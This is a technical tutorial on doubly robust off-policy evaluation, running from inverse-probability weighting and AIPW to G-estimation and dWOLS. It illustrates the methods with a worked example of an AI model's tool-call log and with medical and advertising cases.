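# Doubly robust evaluation of partially specified policies from logged data: from G-estimation to AI decision logs

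## Judging a policy from a log made by another policy

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one way of making decisions would have worked, using records of decisions made another way. A health service may want to use years of prescription records to estimate how its patients would have fared under a new guideline. A company may want to use records of millions of sessions with an AI assistant to estimate what a revised assistant would have achieved in them. Researchers in both biostatistics and machine learning study this problem, and both fields use a family of methods called doubly robust. These methods fit two statistical models to the records, and with enough records their estimates approach the truth even if one of the models is wrong.

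Running the new policy would show more directly how well it performs, but trials are slow and sometimes dangerous. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) explain in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* that an experiment on Bing's advertising system needs a complete implementation of the change, typically lasts a couple of months, and can use only a limited share of the traffic. The case against live trials is stronger for agents built on large language models (LLMs), which browse websites or run code over many turns. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* that each live run costs money and may have irreversible side effects.

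### Logs, policies and values

A log is a record of contexts, the actions taken in them and the outcomes that followed. The history of a decision is everything in the log before that decision, including earlier actions. In WebShop, a shopping benchmark that Liu and colleagues use as an example, the agent sees a web page and an instruction, writes an action such as a search or a click on "buy now", and gets the next page. Its history at any moment is all the pages and actions so far.

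A policy is a rule that gives, for each history, the probability of each possible action. The behaviour policy is the process that chose the actions in the log, whether a clinician, a model or a user. The target policy is the one the analyst wants to evaluate without running it, and its value is the average outcome if it made the decisions. Clinical researchers call a policy an "adaptive treatment strategy", "dynamic treatment regime" or "adaptive intervention", which Moodie lists as synonyms in *Estimating adaptive treatment strategies for survival outcomes*. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) matches the two vocabularies, with the patient's characteristics as the context and the treatment as the action.

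Often the log does not include the probabilities with which the behaviour policy chose actions, so the analyst has to estimate them from the logged data. This estimate is the behaviour model, which biostatisticians call the treatment model or propensity model. It may differ from the probabilities the behaviour policy actually used.

### The outcome that nobody sees

Suppose a task reaches an assistant that can either call a tool, say a calculator, or answer unaided. Two results are conceivable, one if it makes the call and one if it does not. The choice determines which of them the log will show, and the other stays unknown for good. Statisticians call the pair potential outcomes and write $Y(1)$ for the result with the call and $Y(0)$ for the result without it. The value of always calling the tool is then the average of $Y(1)$ over all tasks, including those on which the assistant made no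 call. For a target policy $\pi$ that chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid H)$ after history $H$, the value is

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid H)\,Y(a)\Big].$$

The tasks with a call are rarely a fair sample of all tasks. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) illustrates this problem with twenty relatives of Zeus, 13 of whom receive a heart transplant. By construction, ten of the twenty would die if all received a transplant and ten would die if none did, so the operation makes no difference on average. Yet 7 of the 13 recipients die, compared with 3 of the 7 others. The recipients were sicker to begin with, with 69% in critical condition compared with 43% of the others.

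### A tool that looks harmful

An invented log for the assistant shows the same problem. It holds 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones. The assistant calls its tool on 50% of the easy tasks and 90% of the hard ones, chosen at random within each difficulty level. The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. We treat the rates in the log as exact, so there is no sampling error.

| Tasks | With the tool | Success rate | Without the tool | Success rate |
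|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 450 of 500 | 0.90 | 400 of 500 | 0.80 |
| Hard | 540 of 900 | 0.60 | 30 of 100 | 0.30 |
| All | 990 of 1,400 | 0.707 | 430 of 600 | 0.717 |

The tool raises the success rate by 0.10 on easy tasks and by 0.30 on hard ones, but the raw averages in the bottom row make it look slightly harmful, with a gain of −0.01. This is because hard tasks are 64% of those with a call and only 17% of those without one, so the row compares the tool on mostly hard tasks with the unaided assistant on mostly easy ones. On the full set, which is half easy and half hard, always calling the tool gives a success rate of (0.90 + 0.60)/2 = 0.75 and never calling it gives (0.80 + 0.30)/2 = 0.55, a gain of 0.20.

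The set-up is simplified but realistic. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on tasks of graded difficulty and found many tool calls even where the model could have answered alone. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Prompts that described tools as expensive reduced the number of calls, but they also reduced accuracy by an amount that depended on difficulty. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 17.3 points of accuracy per saved call on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that on roughly a quarter to a half of queries, the decision whether to call a tool did not match what the model could do unaided. These imperfect choices are useful to an evaluator because they leave records of both actions on similar tasks.

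Reversals like the one in the table also occur in real records. Bottou and colleagues describe a comparison of two kidney-stone treatments in which open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%), but its overall rate was lower because doctors had used it for most of the large stones. In Bing's logs, users clicked more often on the second advertisement of a page when the system expected many clicks on the first (7.5% against 6.2%). Splitting the pages by the expected clicks on the second advertisement reversed the difference in both halves. The most likely explanation was the user's intention, since people searching for something to buy click more on everything. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) warn of a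 similar problem with LLM routers, which send each query to one of several models. If a router sends the harder queries to the larger model, that model looks worse in the router's records than it is.

### Three conditions

Splitting by difficulty gave the right answer in the tool example because three conditions hold there. *Causal Inference* calls these conditions "often heroic" when the data do not come from an experiment.

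Consistency requires the logged outcome after an action to be the potential outcome of that same action as the target policy would carry it out. The textbook's example of a failure is treating "heart transplant" as a single action when surgeons of unequal skill perform it. In the tool log, suppose that half the calls on hard tasks went to an old version of the tool, with a success rate of 0.50, and half to a new version, with a success rate of 0.70. The average is still 0.60, so the log still yields 0.75 for always calling the tool, but that is the value of using this mix of versions. A target policy that would use only the new version is worth (0.90 + 0.70)/2 = 0.80.

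The second condition, no unmeasured confounding, requires that nothing outside the log influence both the choice of action and the outcome. In symbols, $Y(a)$ is independent of the action $A$ given $H$, which epidemiologists call "conditional exchangeability". The condition fails in the example if the difficulty of each task is missing from the log. That leaves only the figures of 0.707 with the tool and 0.717 without it, and two million such records would be no better than two thousand. An analyst also cannot detect the failure from the log, because a test would need the results of calling the tool on tasks where the assistant did not call it, and the log has no such results. The analyst has to argue for the condition from knowledge of how the choices were made.

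Overlap, or positivity, requires the behaviour policy to have some chance of taking every action the target policy might take, for each history that can arise. In symbols, $b(a\mid h)>0$ wherever $\pi(a\mid h)>0$. Suppose the assistant had called its tool on every hard task. A policy of always calling the tool would still be easy to evaluate, but the log would contain no hard tasks attempted without it. The success rate on those tasks without the tool could be anything from 0 to 1, so the value of never calling it could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.90. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) develops bounds of this kind and narrows them by assuming that outcomes vary smoothly.

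Software will usually still print a single number. An analyst who assumes that the tool adds 0.10 everywhere, as it does on easy tasks, would estimate the unaided rate on hard tasks as 0.50 and the overall rate as 0.65, when the true overall rate is 0.55. Weighting, the second of the two estimators below, would return 0.40 because it in effect scores every missing hard task as a failure. The analyst can check for this problem by counting how often each action occurs in each kind of history.

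When a policy makes several decisions in a row, the conditions have to hold at each one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states them for that case, where the history at each decision includes every earlier state, action and reward.

### Two ways to compute the value

The first method predicts outcomes. The analyst fits an outcome model $\hat m(h,a)$, a prediction of the outcome from the history and the action, and then asks of every record in the log, whichever action it shows, what the model predicts under the target policy:

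$$\hat V_{\text{outcome}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a\mid H_i)\,\hat m(H_i,a).$$

Dudík and colleagues call this the direct method, and epidemiologists know it as standardization. In the tool example, the outcome model is the four success rates in the table. If the policy is to always call the tool, the model predicts a success rate of 0.90 on the 1,000 easy tasks and 0.60 on the 1,000 hard ones, for 1,500 successes in 2,000 tasks, or 0.75. If the policy is to never call it, the model predicts 800 + 300 = 1,100 successes, or 0.55. The target policy may also call the tool on hard tasks only, which gives a predicted success rate of (0.80 + 0.60)/2 = 0.70. That is almost the 0.71 that the assistant achieved in the log, with 1,000 calls instead of 1,400.

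Inverse-probability weighting needs no prediction of outcomes. It keeps the outcomes that did occur and corrects the proportions in which the log contains them. Each record gets an importance weight, the probability of its action under the target policy divided by the probability under the behaviour policy, for which the analyst puts in the behaviour model $\hat b$:

$$\hat V_{\text{weighted}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(A_i\mid H_i)}{\hat b(A_i\mid H_i)}\,Y_i.$$

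Horvitz and Thompson proposed the idea in 1952 for surveys that sample some people with higher probability than others. To evaluate the policy of always calling, we give records without a call weight zero. An easy task with a call gets weight 1/0.5 = 2, since it stands for itself and for one easy task on which the assistant made no call. A hard task with a call gets weight 1/0.9, about 1.11. The 450 easy successes then count as 900 and the 540 hard ones as 600, which again gives 1,500 successes in 2,000 tasks, or 0.75. For never calling, the weights are 2 for easy tasks and 10 for hard ones, so the 400 easy successes count as 800 and the 30 hard ones as 300, which gives 0.55.

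That the two methods agree is no accident. Write $m(h,a)$ for the true average outcome after action $a$ and history $h$, and take the policy of always choosing $a$. A history occurs with probability $P(h)$, the behaviour policy then picks $a$ with probability $b(a\mid h)$, and the weight divides by the same probability. In a large log the weighted estimate therefore settles at

$$\sum_h P(h)\,b(a\mid h)\,\frac{1}{b(a\mid h)}\,m(h,a)=\sum_h P(h)\,m(h,a),$$

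and the right-hand side is what the outcome model averages. *Causal Inference* gives the proof in full. For a sequence of decisions the weight becomes a product, with one ratio for each step, and *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) states the matching identity.

With two kinds of task and two actions, an analyst can read both the outcome model and the behaviour model off a table. In a log of conversations, hardly any history occurs twice, so both models have to generalise from one history to others. Dudík and colleagues find the outcome-model estimate prone to bias, partly because the analyst usually fits the model without regard to the target policy, so it may be inaccurate for the actions that policy would choose. Weighting is less prone to bias if the behaviour probabilities are right, but its estimates vary more from one log to the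 next, especially when the two policies differ greatly.

### When the behaviour model is wrong

Suppose now that the analyst has the difficulty of every task on file but leaves it out of the behaviour model. The assistant called its tool on 1,400 of 2,000 tasks, so the model gives every task the same probability of a call, 0.7. Every task with a call gets the weight 1/0.7, about 1.43, and the estimate for always calling is

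$$\frac{1}{2000}\cdot\frac{450+540}{0.7}=0.707.$$

This is the raw average from the table. The same model gives 0.717 for never calling the tool, so the tool again looks harmful. In the derivation above, $b$ and $\hat b$ no longer cancel. The remaining factor $b/\hat b$ is 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 for easy tasks and 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 for hard ones, so the estimate measures the tool on a set of 714 easy and 1,286 hard tasks.

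The usual quick checks would miss the mistake, because the model gets the overall rate of calls exactly right and its weights average 1 over the whole log, as the correct weights do. Only a check within each level of difficulty would expose it, and an analyst who thought to run that check would probably have already included difficulty in the model. Collecting more of the same data would not fix the mistake. An outcome model that leaves out difficulty is no better, because it predicts 0.707 for every task with a call, so its estimate is 0.707.

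A developer can rule this error out by storing the probability of each action at the moment of choice, which Dudík and colleagues call "perfect logging". Many logs lack these probabilities. Lee and Paik (2024), in *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy*, give human decisions as an example where the analyst has to estimate them. Liu and colleagues treat the behaviour policy as unknown for LLM agents, since one log may mix several models, prompts and agent versions. *OTROPE* (2026) presents a method for evaluating LLMs without these probabilities, and lists misspecification among the drawbacks of estimating them.

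The analyst with the constant 0.7 is still better off than one whose log never recorded difficulty. Both arrive at 0.707, but the first analyst's log includes difficulty, which an outcome model could use. The next question is whether this second model can repair the error in the first model.

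## Double robustness for a single decision

It can, provided that the outcome model itself includes difficulty. The analyst begins with the outcome model's estimate and uses the behaviour model only to correct it. In the notation of the previous section, the weighted doubly robust estimator is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid H_i)\,\hat m(H_i,a)+\frac{\pi(A_i\mid H_i)}{\hat b(A_i\mid H_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat m(H_i,A_i)\big)\Big].$$

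The inner sum is the outcome model's prediction for record $i$ under the target policy. The other term corrects this prediction by multiplying the model's error on the logged action, $Y_i-\hat m(H_i,A_i)$, by the importance weight, so that the error also counts for similar records on which the behaviour policy chose another action. If $\hat m$ is zero everywhere, the estimator reduces to inverse-probability weighting. Biostatisticians call the method augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW).

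### Why one right model is enough

Take the policy of always choosing action $a$, and suppose the analyst fitted both models on separate data, so that they are fixed here. As in the previous section, weighting leaves a factor of $b/\hat b$ for each history, so the correction averages $(b/\hat b)(m-\hat m)$. Adding the prediction $\hat m$ and subtracting the true mean $m$ leaves an error of $(1-b/\hat b)(\hat m-m)$, and the bias is its average over histories:

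$$\text{bias}=\sum_h P(h)\Big(1-\frac{b(a\mid h)}{\hat b(a\mid h)}\Big)\big(\hat m(h,a)-m(h,a)\big).$$

The first factor is the error of the behaviour model and the second is the error of the outcome model. The bias is zero if either factor is zero for every history. It is also zero if one model is right wherever the other is wrong, for example if the outcome model is right on easy tasks and the behaviour model is right on hard ones. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) derives this formula and compares it with those for the simpler methods. Using the outcome model alone gives a bias equal to its average error, and weighting alone gives a bias equal in size to the average of $(1-b/\hat b)\,m$.

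For the policy of always calling the tool, the correct behaviour model gives the probability of a tool call as 0.5 on easy tasks and 0.9 on hard ones. The correct outcome model gives the expected outcome after a tool call as 0.90 on easy tasks and 0.60 on hard ones. The wrong models leave out difficulty and use constants, 0.7 for the behaviour model and 0.707 for the outcome model.

| Behaviour model | Outcome model | Prediction | Correction | Estimate |
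|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.750 | 0 | 0.750 |
| Right | Constant 0.707 | 0.707 | +0.043 | 0.750 |
| Constant 0.7 | Right | 0.750 | 0 | 0.750 |
| Constant 0.7 | Constant 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 | 0.707 |

In the second row, the prediction is 0.193 too low for easy tasks and 0.107 too high for hard ones. The right weights make the two groups count equally, so the correction is (0.193 − 0.107)/2 = 0.043. In the third row, the weights are wrong, but the errors they multiply cancel. On easy tasks, 450 successes are 0.10 above the prediction and 50 failures are 0.90 below it, so the weighted errors sum to zero as long as all these tasks have the same weight.

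When both models are constants, the easy records raise the estimate exactly as much as the hard ones lower it, so it stays at 0.707. The bias formula gives the same result, with a bias of −0.055 for easy tasks and −0.031 for hard ones, or −0.043 on average. Double robustness does not protect against unmeasured confounding, because neither model can include a variable missing from the log.

Because the combined estimate's error depends on the product of the two models' errors, it is also small when both models are slightly wrong. Suppose the behaviour model gives 0.6 and 0.8 instead of the correct 0.5 and 0.9, and the outcome model gives 0.85 and 0.55 instead of the correct 0.90 and 0.60. The outcome model alone then gives an estimate of 0.700 and weighting alone gives 0.713, but combining them gives 0.749. This accuracy is partly luck, because the combined estimate's errors on easy and hard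 tasks have opposite signs and partly cancel. If they had the same sign, the estimate would still be off by only 0.007.

### From surveys to machine learning

In 1976 Cassel, Särndal and Wretman proposed correcting a prediction by a weighted average of its errors in sample surveys, where the design fixes the selection probabilities. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao developed a more general version in 1994 for regressions with missing data. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, credit a 1999 paper by Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins with the result that the most efficient estimator in this class needs only one of its two models to be right. In 2005 Bang and Robins recommended such estimators for routine use because they give the analyst "two chances to get nearly correct inferences".

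Dudík, Langford and Li brought the method to machine learning in 2011 for contextual bandits, the field's term for single decisions with a recorded context and an outcome for the chosen action only. Their paper gives the bias and variance for a log of any size and for arbitrary errors in both models, whereas most earlier analyses had studied what happens as the data grow without limit. They also tested the method on nine public classification datasets, revealing the result for only one randomly chosen label per example. Because the selection probabilities were known, weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, but the doubly robust estimator varied less. A linear outcome model alone had a much larger bias.

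Double robustness is a consistency property, meaning that with enough records the estimate approaches the true value if at least one of the two models is right. Low variance, valid confidence intervals and good behaviour when both models are slightly wrong all need extra conditions, though readers often credit the method with them. Kang and Schafer tested what happens when both models are slightly wrong, and Tsiatis and Davidian (2007) observed in their response, *Comment*, that the topic "still engenders some confusion and disagreement".

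### Two slightly wrong models

Kang and Schafer's simulation estimates the average of an outcome that is missing for half of the people. This has the same form as estimating the value of always calling the tool, where the outcome of a call is missing for tasks without one. Each person has four independent standard normal traits $z_1,\dots,z_4$. The outcome is $210+27.4z_1+13.7(z_2+z_3+z_4)$ plus noise with variance 1, and the probability of observing it is a logistic function of $-z_1+0.5z_2-0.25z_3-0.1z_4$. People with a high $z_1$ have higher outcomes and go missing more often, so the observed outcomes average 200 when the true mean is 210.

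The analyst sees only four distorted versions of the traits, such as $\exp(z_1/2)$, and fits an ordinary linear regression for the outcome and a logistic regression for the chance of observing it. Both models are wrong, but in one sample of 200 people they passed the usual checks. The linear regression explained 81% of the variance, and each wrong model's fitted values had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the right one. Kang and Schafer drew 1,000 samples at each of two sizes. The table gives the root-mean-square errors for samples of 1,000 people, where "behaviour model" means the model of who is observed.

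| Method | Both right | Only behaviour model right | Only outcome model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | 1.17 | 1.72 | 1.17 | 1.72 |
| Weighting alone | 1.81 | 1.81 | 12.10 | 12.10 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 1.17 | 1.75 | 1.49 | 157.21 |
| Doubly robust by weighted regression | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 3.33 |

The weighted doubly robust estimator worked as the theory predicts when one of its models was right, but when both were wrong its bias was −21.03, compared with −0.84 for the outcome model alone. More data increased its error, which had been 12.96 for samples of 200 people. A few extreme samples account for much of this, but the median absolute error, which they hardly affect, was also higher, at 5.32 compared with 1.15 for the outcome model. Kang and Schafer concluded that "two wrong models are not better than one", at least in some settings.

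Two decent models can do this because the factor $1-b/\hat b$ in the bias formula can never exceed 1 but has no lower limit when $\hat b$ is too small. In the tool log, the policy of never calling the tool has a true value of 0.55, and the assistant attempts 10% of hard tasks unaided. Suppose the behaviour model puts this at 1%, and the outcome model predicts a success rate of 0.35 on these tasks where the truth is 0.30. The outcome model alone gives 0.575. The correction multiplies the outcome model's small error by a weight of 100 instead of 10, which lowers the estimate to 0.325.

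Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, repeated the simulation and found such weights. In one sample, a person's true inverse probability was 38.7 but the estimated one was 17,068, and the doubly robust estimate was −2,213. Removing the two worst samples reduced the estimator's variance from 6,854 to 890. Robins and colleagues noted that Robins and Wang had warned of this case in 2000 and advised that an outcome model alone may then be preferable.

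Robins and colleagues also argued that the outcome model had done well by luck. The traits predict the outcome almost perfectly in this design, and the wrong regression happens to extrapolate well to the people whose outcomes are missing. To test this, they kept the same simulated population but swapped which half of the outcomes the analyst sees. With both models wrong and 1,000 people per sample, the outcome model alone now had a mean squared error of 26.62, while the five doubly robust versions ranged from 8.94 to 11.53. Simple weighting, which had failed badly before, had the lowest error at 6.43.

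So the ranking of methods depends on features of the data that an analyst usually cannot check. Kang and Schafer argue that the first simulation of Bang and Robins favoured the doubly robust method, because the estimated probabilities stayed between 0.25 and 0.5 in large samples and the wrong outcome model had almost no predictive power.

Despite the tone of the exchange, both camps warn against extreme weights and found that the way of combining the models matters. The estimator in the last row of the table uses an outcome model fitted by weighted regression, with weights $1/\hat b$. This makes the weighted errors sum to zero, so the estimator needs no separate correction and is still doubly robust. For success rates, an analyst can also choose a version that always stays between 0 and 1. Plain weighting has no such limit. Robins and colleagues calculate that one success with an estimated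 probability $\hat b$ below 1/17,000 would have put the estimated success rate among 1,000 people above 17.

They also suggest fitting several models of each kind and comparing the estimates from every pair. If a behaviour model is right, its estimates should agree across all the outcome models, and vice versa. In the four-case table above, the right behaviour model gives 0.750 with both outcome models, but the constant 0.7 gives 0.750 with one and 0.707 with the other, which counts against it. The test can miss an error if all the models of one kind share a fault, such as omitting the same variable.

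### Precision and the choice of outcome model

Even with the right behaviour probabilities, the quality of the outcome model affects how much the estimate varies from one log to the next. Write $\sigma^2(h)$ for the variance of the outcome given the history and the target action. For a policy that always takes the same action, the variance formula of Dudík, Langford and Li then becomes

$$n\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{\text{DR}})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\sigma^2}{b}\Big]+\mathrm{Var}(m)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1-b}{b}(\hat m-m)^2\Big].$$

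Only the last term depends on the outcome model. For weighting alone, $m^2$ takes the place of $(\hat m-m)^2$, so the doubly robust estimator is more precise if the model's errors are smaller than the outcomes themselves where that term gives them the most weight. A poor model can make it less precise than weighting alone. For the policy of never calling the tool, weighting alone has a standard error of 0.0316 with 2,000 records. Adding the right outcome model reduces it to 0.0252. Adding the constant 0.717, the raw success rate without the tool, increases it to 0.0321, though the estimate still centres on 0.55. *Improved Doubly Robust Estimation in Marginal Mean Models for Dynamic Regimes* (Sun, Ertefaie and colleagues, 2020) considers wrong outcome models more likely than not in the medical problems it studies, which involve several decisions.

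*More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) fits the outcome model to minimise the variance of the final estimate. For a policy that does not randomise, this means running a regression on the records whose logged action matches the policy's choice, with weights $(1-b)/b^2$, where $b$ is the behaviour policy's probability of taking that action. An ordinary regression would weight these records equally, and a common alternative uses $1/b$. The new weights give more influence to actions that the behaviour policy rarely took, because the correction multiplies the model's errors most for those actions.

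The effect is clear if the analyst uses a single constant for the unaided success rate. The log contains 500 easy and 100 hard tasks without a call.

| Weights in the fit | Easy | Hard | Fitted constant | Standard error of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 0.717 | 0.0321 |
| $1/b$ | 2 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.0282 |
| $(1-b)/b^2$ | 2 | 90 | 0.35 | 0.0263 |

The constant 0.35 is a poor prediction for easy tasks, but it gives most of the precision that the right model would. Farajtabar and colleagues found the same ranking on a handwritten-digit dataset where the behaviour policy chose at random. The root-mean-square error was 0.0412 with equal weights, 0.0314 with $1/b$ and 0.0138 with their method, compared with 0.0450 for weighting alone. On a dataset of vehicle types their method gained less, reducing the error from 0.0604 to 0.0549. They assume the analyst knows the behaviour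 probabilities. If the analyst must estimate them, a mistake in $\hat b$ also distorts the fit of the outcome model.

### Confidence intervals

The bias and variance formulas so far assume models fitted on separate data. This matters because flexible models such as neural networks can memorise the records they learn from. A behaviour model that memorised the tool log would give each of the 1,400 calls a probability of 1. Every weight would then be 1, and weighting alone would return 990/2,000 = 0.495. An outcome model that memorised the log would make no errors on it, so the correction would be zero however bad its predictions were for other tasks.

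Dudík, Langford and Li avoid this by fitting the models on one part of the data and evaluating on the other, so the final estimate uses only some of the records. Cross-fitting lets the analyst average over all of them. The analyst divides the log into, for example, five parts, fits both models on four, applies them to the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. Each record's predictions then come from models fitted without it.

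Cross-fitting removes the effect of memorising, but the models still contain errors. An ordinary 95% interval allows for sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, but not for bias, so the bias must shrink faster. Because the bias is an average of products, it is at most the root-mean-square error of one model times that of the other (with the behaviour model's error measured as $1-b/\hat b$). The product-rate condition is therefore that the product of the two errors must shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$. It is enough for each error to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, a rate that Robins and colleagues also give. This is a much weaker requirement than the outcome model would have to meet if it were used alone.

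Suppose both errors shrink as $n^{-0.3}$. With 10,000 records, each is about 0.063, so the bias is at most 0.004, while the sampling error is on the order of 0.01. With a million records, the bound on the bias falls to 0.00025 and the sampling error to 0.001. The bias therefore becomes less important relative to the sampling error as the number of records grows.

Suppose instead that the behaviour model's error stays at 0.29 however many records there are, as with the constant 0.7 in the tool example, while the outcome model's error still shrinks as $n^{-0.3}$. The bias can then be as large as 0.018 with 10,000 records and 0.0045 with a million. The estimate still converges to the truth, but in this worst case the bias grows from 1.8 to 4.5 standard errors. A 95% interval then contains the true value about 56% of the time with 10,000 records and less than 1% of the time with a million.

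This problem arises with flexible models. If the outcome model is a regression with a fixed number of coefficients and the right form, its error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, and intervals can be valid even when the other model is wrong, as long as the standard error accounts for fitting both. But such a regression is unlikely to have the right form when the history is long and varied.

There is also a repair for flexible models. Van der Laan proposed it in 2014, and Benkeser and colleagues simplified it in 2017, according to the documentation of the R package *drtmle*. The method adds auxiliary regressions to the two main models. One predicts the outcome model's errors from the estimated probability of the action, and another predicts the action from the estimated outcome. In the simplified version, each auxiliary regression has a single predictor, however long the history is, so the analyst can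 estimate it well even if one of the main models is wrong. The procedure then adjusts the main models until the average weighted error of the outcome model and two other averages, built from the auxiliary regressions, are all close to zero. The value estimate is the average of the adjusted outcome model's predictions.

The resulting intervals are valid in large samples if either main model converges to the truth. Adding the two extra averages to the weighted doubly robust estimator is not enough to achieve this, which the documentation describes as surprising. The documentation still recommends aiming for two good models, because the intervals are narrower when both are right.

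## G-estimation and dWOLS over several decisions

When a policy makes several decisions in a row, a few unlikely actions can make the product of importance weights very large. Biostatisticians often instead estimate how much each action changes the outcome, starting with the last decision and working back to the first. Two of their methods, G-estimation and dynamic weighted ordinary least squares (dWOLS), are doubly robust, and for a choice between two actions they never divide by an estimated probability. But the analyst has to model the effect of each action correctly, which the weighted doubly robust estimator does not require.

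### Splitting the outcome model

For a single decision between an action ($A=1$) and a reference action ($A=0$), any outcome model has two parts:

$$m(h,a)=f(h)+a\,\gamma(h).$$

The blip $\gamma(h)$ is the effect of the action on the mean outcome after history $h$, and the treatment-free model $f(h)$ is the mean outcome without the action. In the tool log, $f$ is 0.80 for easy tasks and 0.30 for hard ones, and $\gamma$ is 0.10 for easy tasks and 0.30 for hard ones. If $x$ is 1 for hard tasks and 0 for easy ones, the blip model is $\gamma(h;\psi)=\psi_0+\psi_1x$, with true values $\psi_0=0.10$ and $\psi_1=0.20$.

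The better action depends only on the sign of the blip. The treatment-free part $f$ is usually harder to model, because it has to cover everything else that affects the outcome. James Robins therefore proposed structural nested mean models, which specify the blip and leave $f$ unspecified. Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014) survey these models in *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation* and regret that applied researchers seldom use them.

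### G-estimation for one decision

G-estimation begins by subtracting the effect of the action from each logged outcome, which leaves $U(\psi)=Y-A\,\gamma(H;\psi)$. With the right $\psi$, this remainder has the same average as the outcome without the action. If there is no unmeasured confounding, it should then be unrelated to the action among records with the same history. The analyst finds the $\psi$ that makes this true by solving

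$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\begin{pmatrix}1\\x_i\end{pmatrix}\big(A_i-\hat b(H_i)\big)\big(Y_i-A_i\,\gamma(H_i;\psi)-\hat f(H_i)\big)=0.$$

Here $\hat b(H)$ is the behaviour model's probability of $A=1$, and $\hat f$ is the fitted treatment-free model. The vector $(1,x_i)$ gives one equation for each parameter.

The proof of double robustness has two steps. If the blip has the right form and $\psi$ is at its true value, the mean of $U$ given the history is $f(H)$, whichever action the record shows. It follows that

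$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A-\hat b)(U-\hat f)\mid H\big]=(b-\hat b)(f-\hat f),$$

which is zero if either model is right. This is again a product of two errors, but now without a division by $\hat b$.

The proof needs a correctly specified blip in its first step. If the analyst's formula $\gamma_\psi$ cannot match the true effect $\gamma$, part of that effect stays in the remainder. The right-hand side then gains the term $b(1-\hat b)(\gamma-\gamma_\psi)$, which no choice of $\psi$ can make zero for every history.

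In the tool log, the analyst can leave difficulty out of either the behaviour model or the treatment-free model and still get 0.10 for easy tasks and 0.30 for hard ones. Leaving it out of both gives −0.011 and −0.009, even though the blip still includes difficulty.

Vansteelandt and Joffe also compare the precision of G-estimation with that of the weighted doubly robust estimator. They assume that the action has the same effect after every history, that the outcome has a constant variance $\sigma^2$, and that both models are right. The variances of the estimated effect are then

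$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\mathbb{E}[b(1-b)]}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{b(1-b)}\Big].$$

With the call probabilities of the tool log, 0.5 and 0.9, these are 5.9 and 7.6 times $\sigma^2/n$. If the assistant called the tool on 99% of hard tasks, they would be 7.7 and 52.5 times $\sigma^2/n$. G-estimation is more precise because records with an almost certain action contribute almost nothing to its equation. It estimates the effect from the other records and relies on the blip to extend it to the records with an almost certain action. If the blip has a separate parameter for hard tasks, the estimate of that parameter still depends on the few hard tasks without a call.

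### The same protection from a weighted regression

Michael Wallace and Erica Moodie introduced dWOLS in 2015 to obtain this robustness from ordinary regression software. Ahmadi Nadi and Wallace (2025), in *Recent advances in doubly-robust weighted ordinary least squares techniques*, review the method and its extensions. The analyst regresses the outcome on the terms of the treatment-free model and on the terms of the blip multiplied by $A$. Each record gets the weight

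$$w=|A-\hat b(H)|,$$

so a record with the action counts $1-\hat b$ and a record without it counts $\hat b$. The less expected the action, the more the record counts.

These weights satisfy the balancing condition $b\,w(h,1)=(1-b)\,w(h,0)$ if the behaviour model is right, since both sides equal $b(1-b)$. After every history, each action then has half of the total weight, so $A-\tfrac12$ has a weighted average of zero. The outcome model can be rewritten as

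$$f(h)+A\gamma(h)=\big[f(h)+\tfrac12\gamma(h)\big]+\big(A-\tfrac12\big)\gamma(h).$$

In the weighted log, the last term is uncorrelated with every function of the history, so an error in the bracket cannot distort the estimated blip. For this split to work, every variable in the blip must also appear in the treatment-free model, which Ahmadi Nadi and Wallace call the strong heredity principle. If the behaviour model is wrong but the blip and the treatment-free model are right, the weights are wrong, but the regression has the correct form and still gives the right coefficients.

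In the tool log, the 900 hard tasks that included a call each get weight 0.1 and the 100 that didn't each get 0.9, so the weights in each group sum to 90. The dWOLS weight is the inverse-probability weight multiplied by $\hat b(1-\hat b)$, so it cannot exceed 1. If the behaviour model's estimate of the chance of an unaided attempt on a hard task were 1% instead of 10%, the inverse-probability weight for such an attempt would be ten times as large, but its dWOLS weight would rise only from 0.9 to 0.99.

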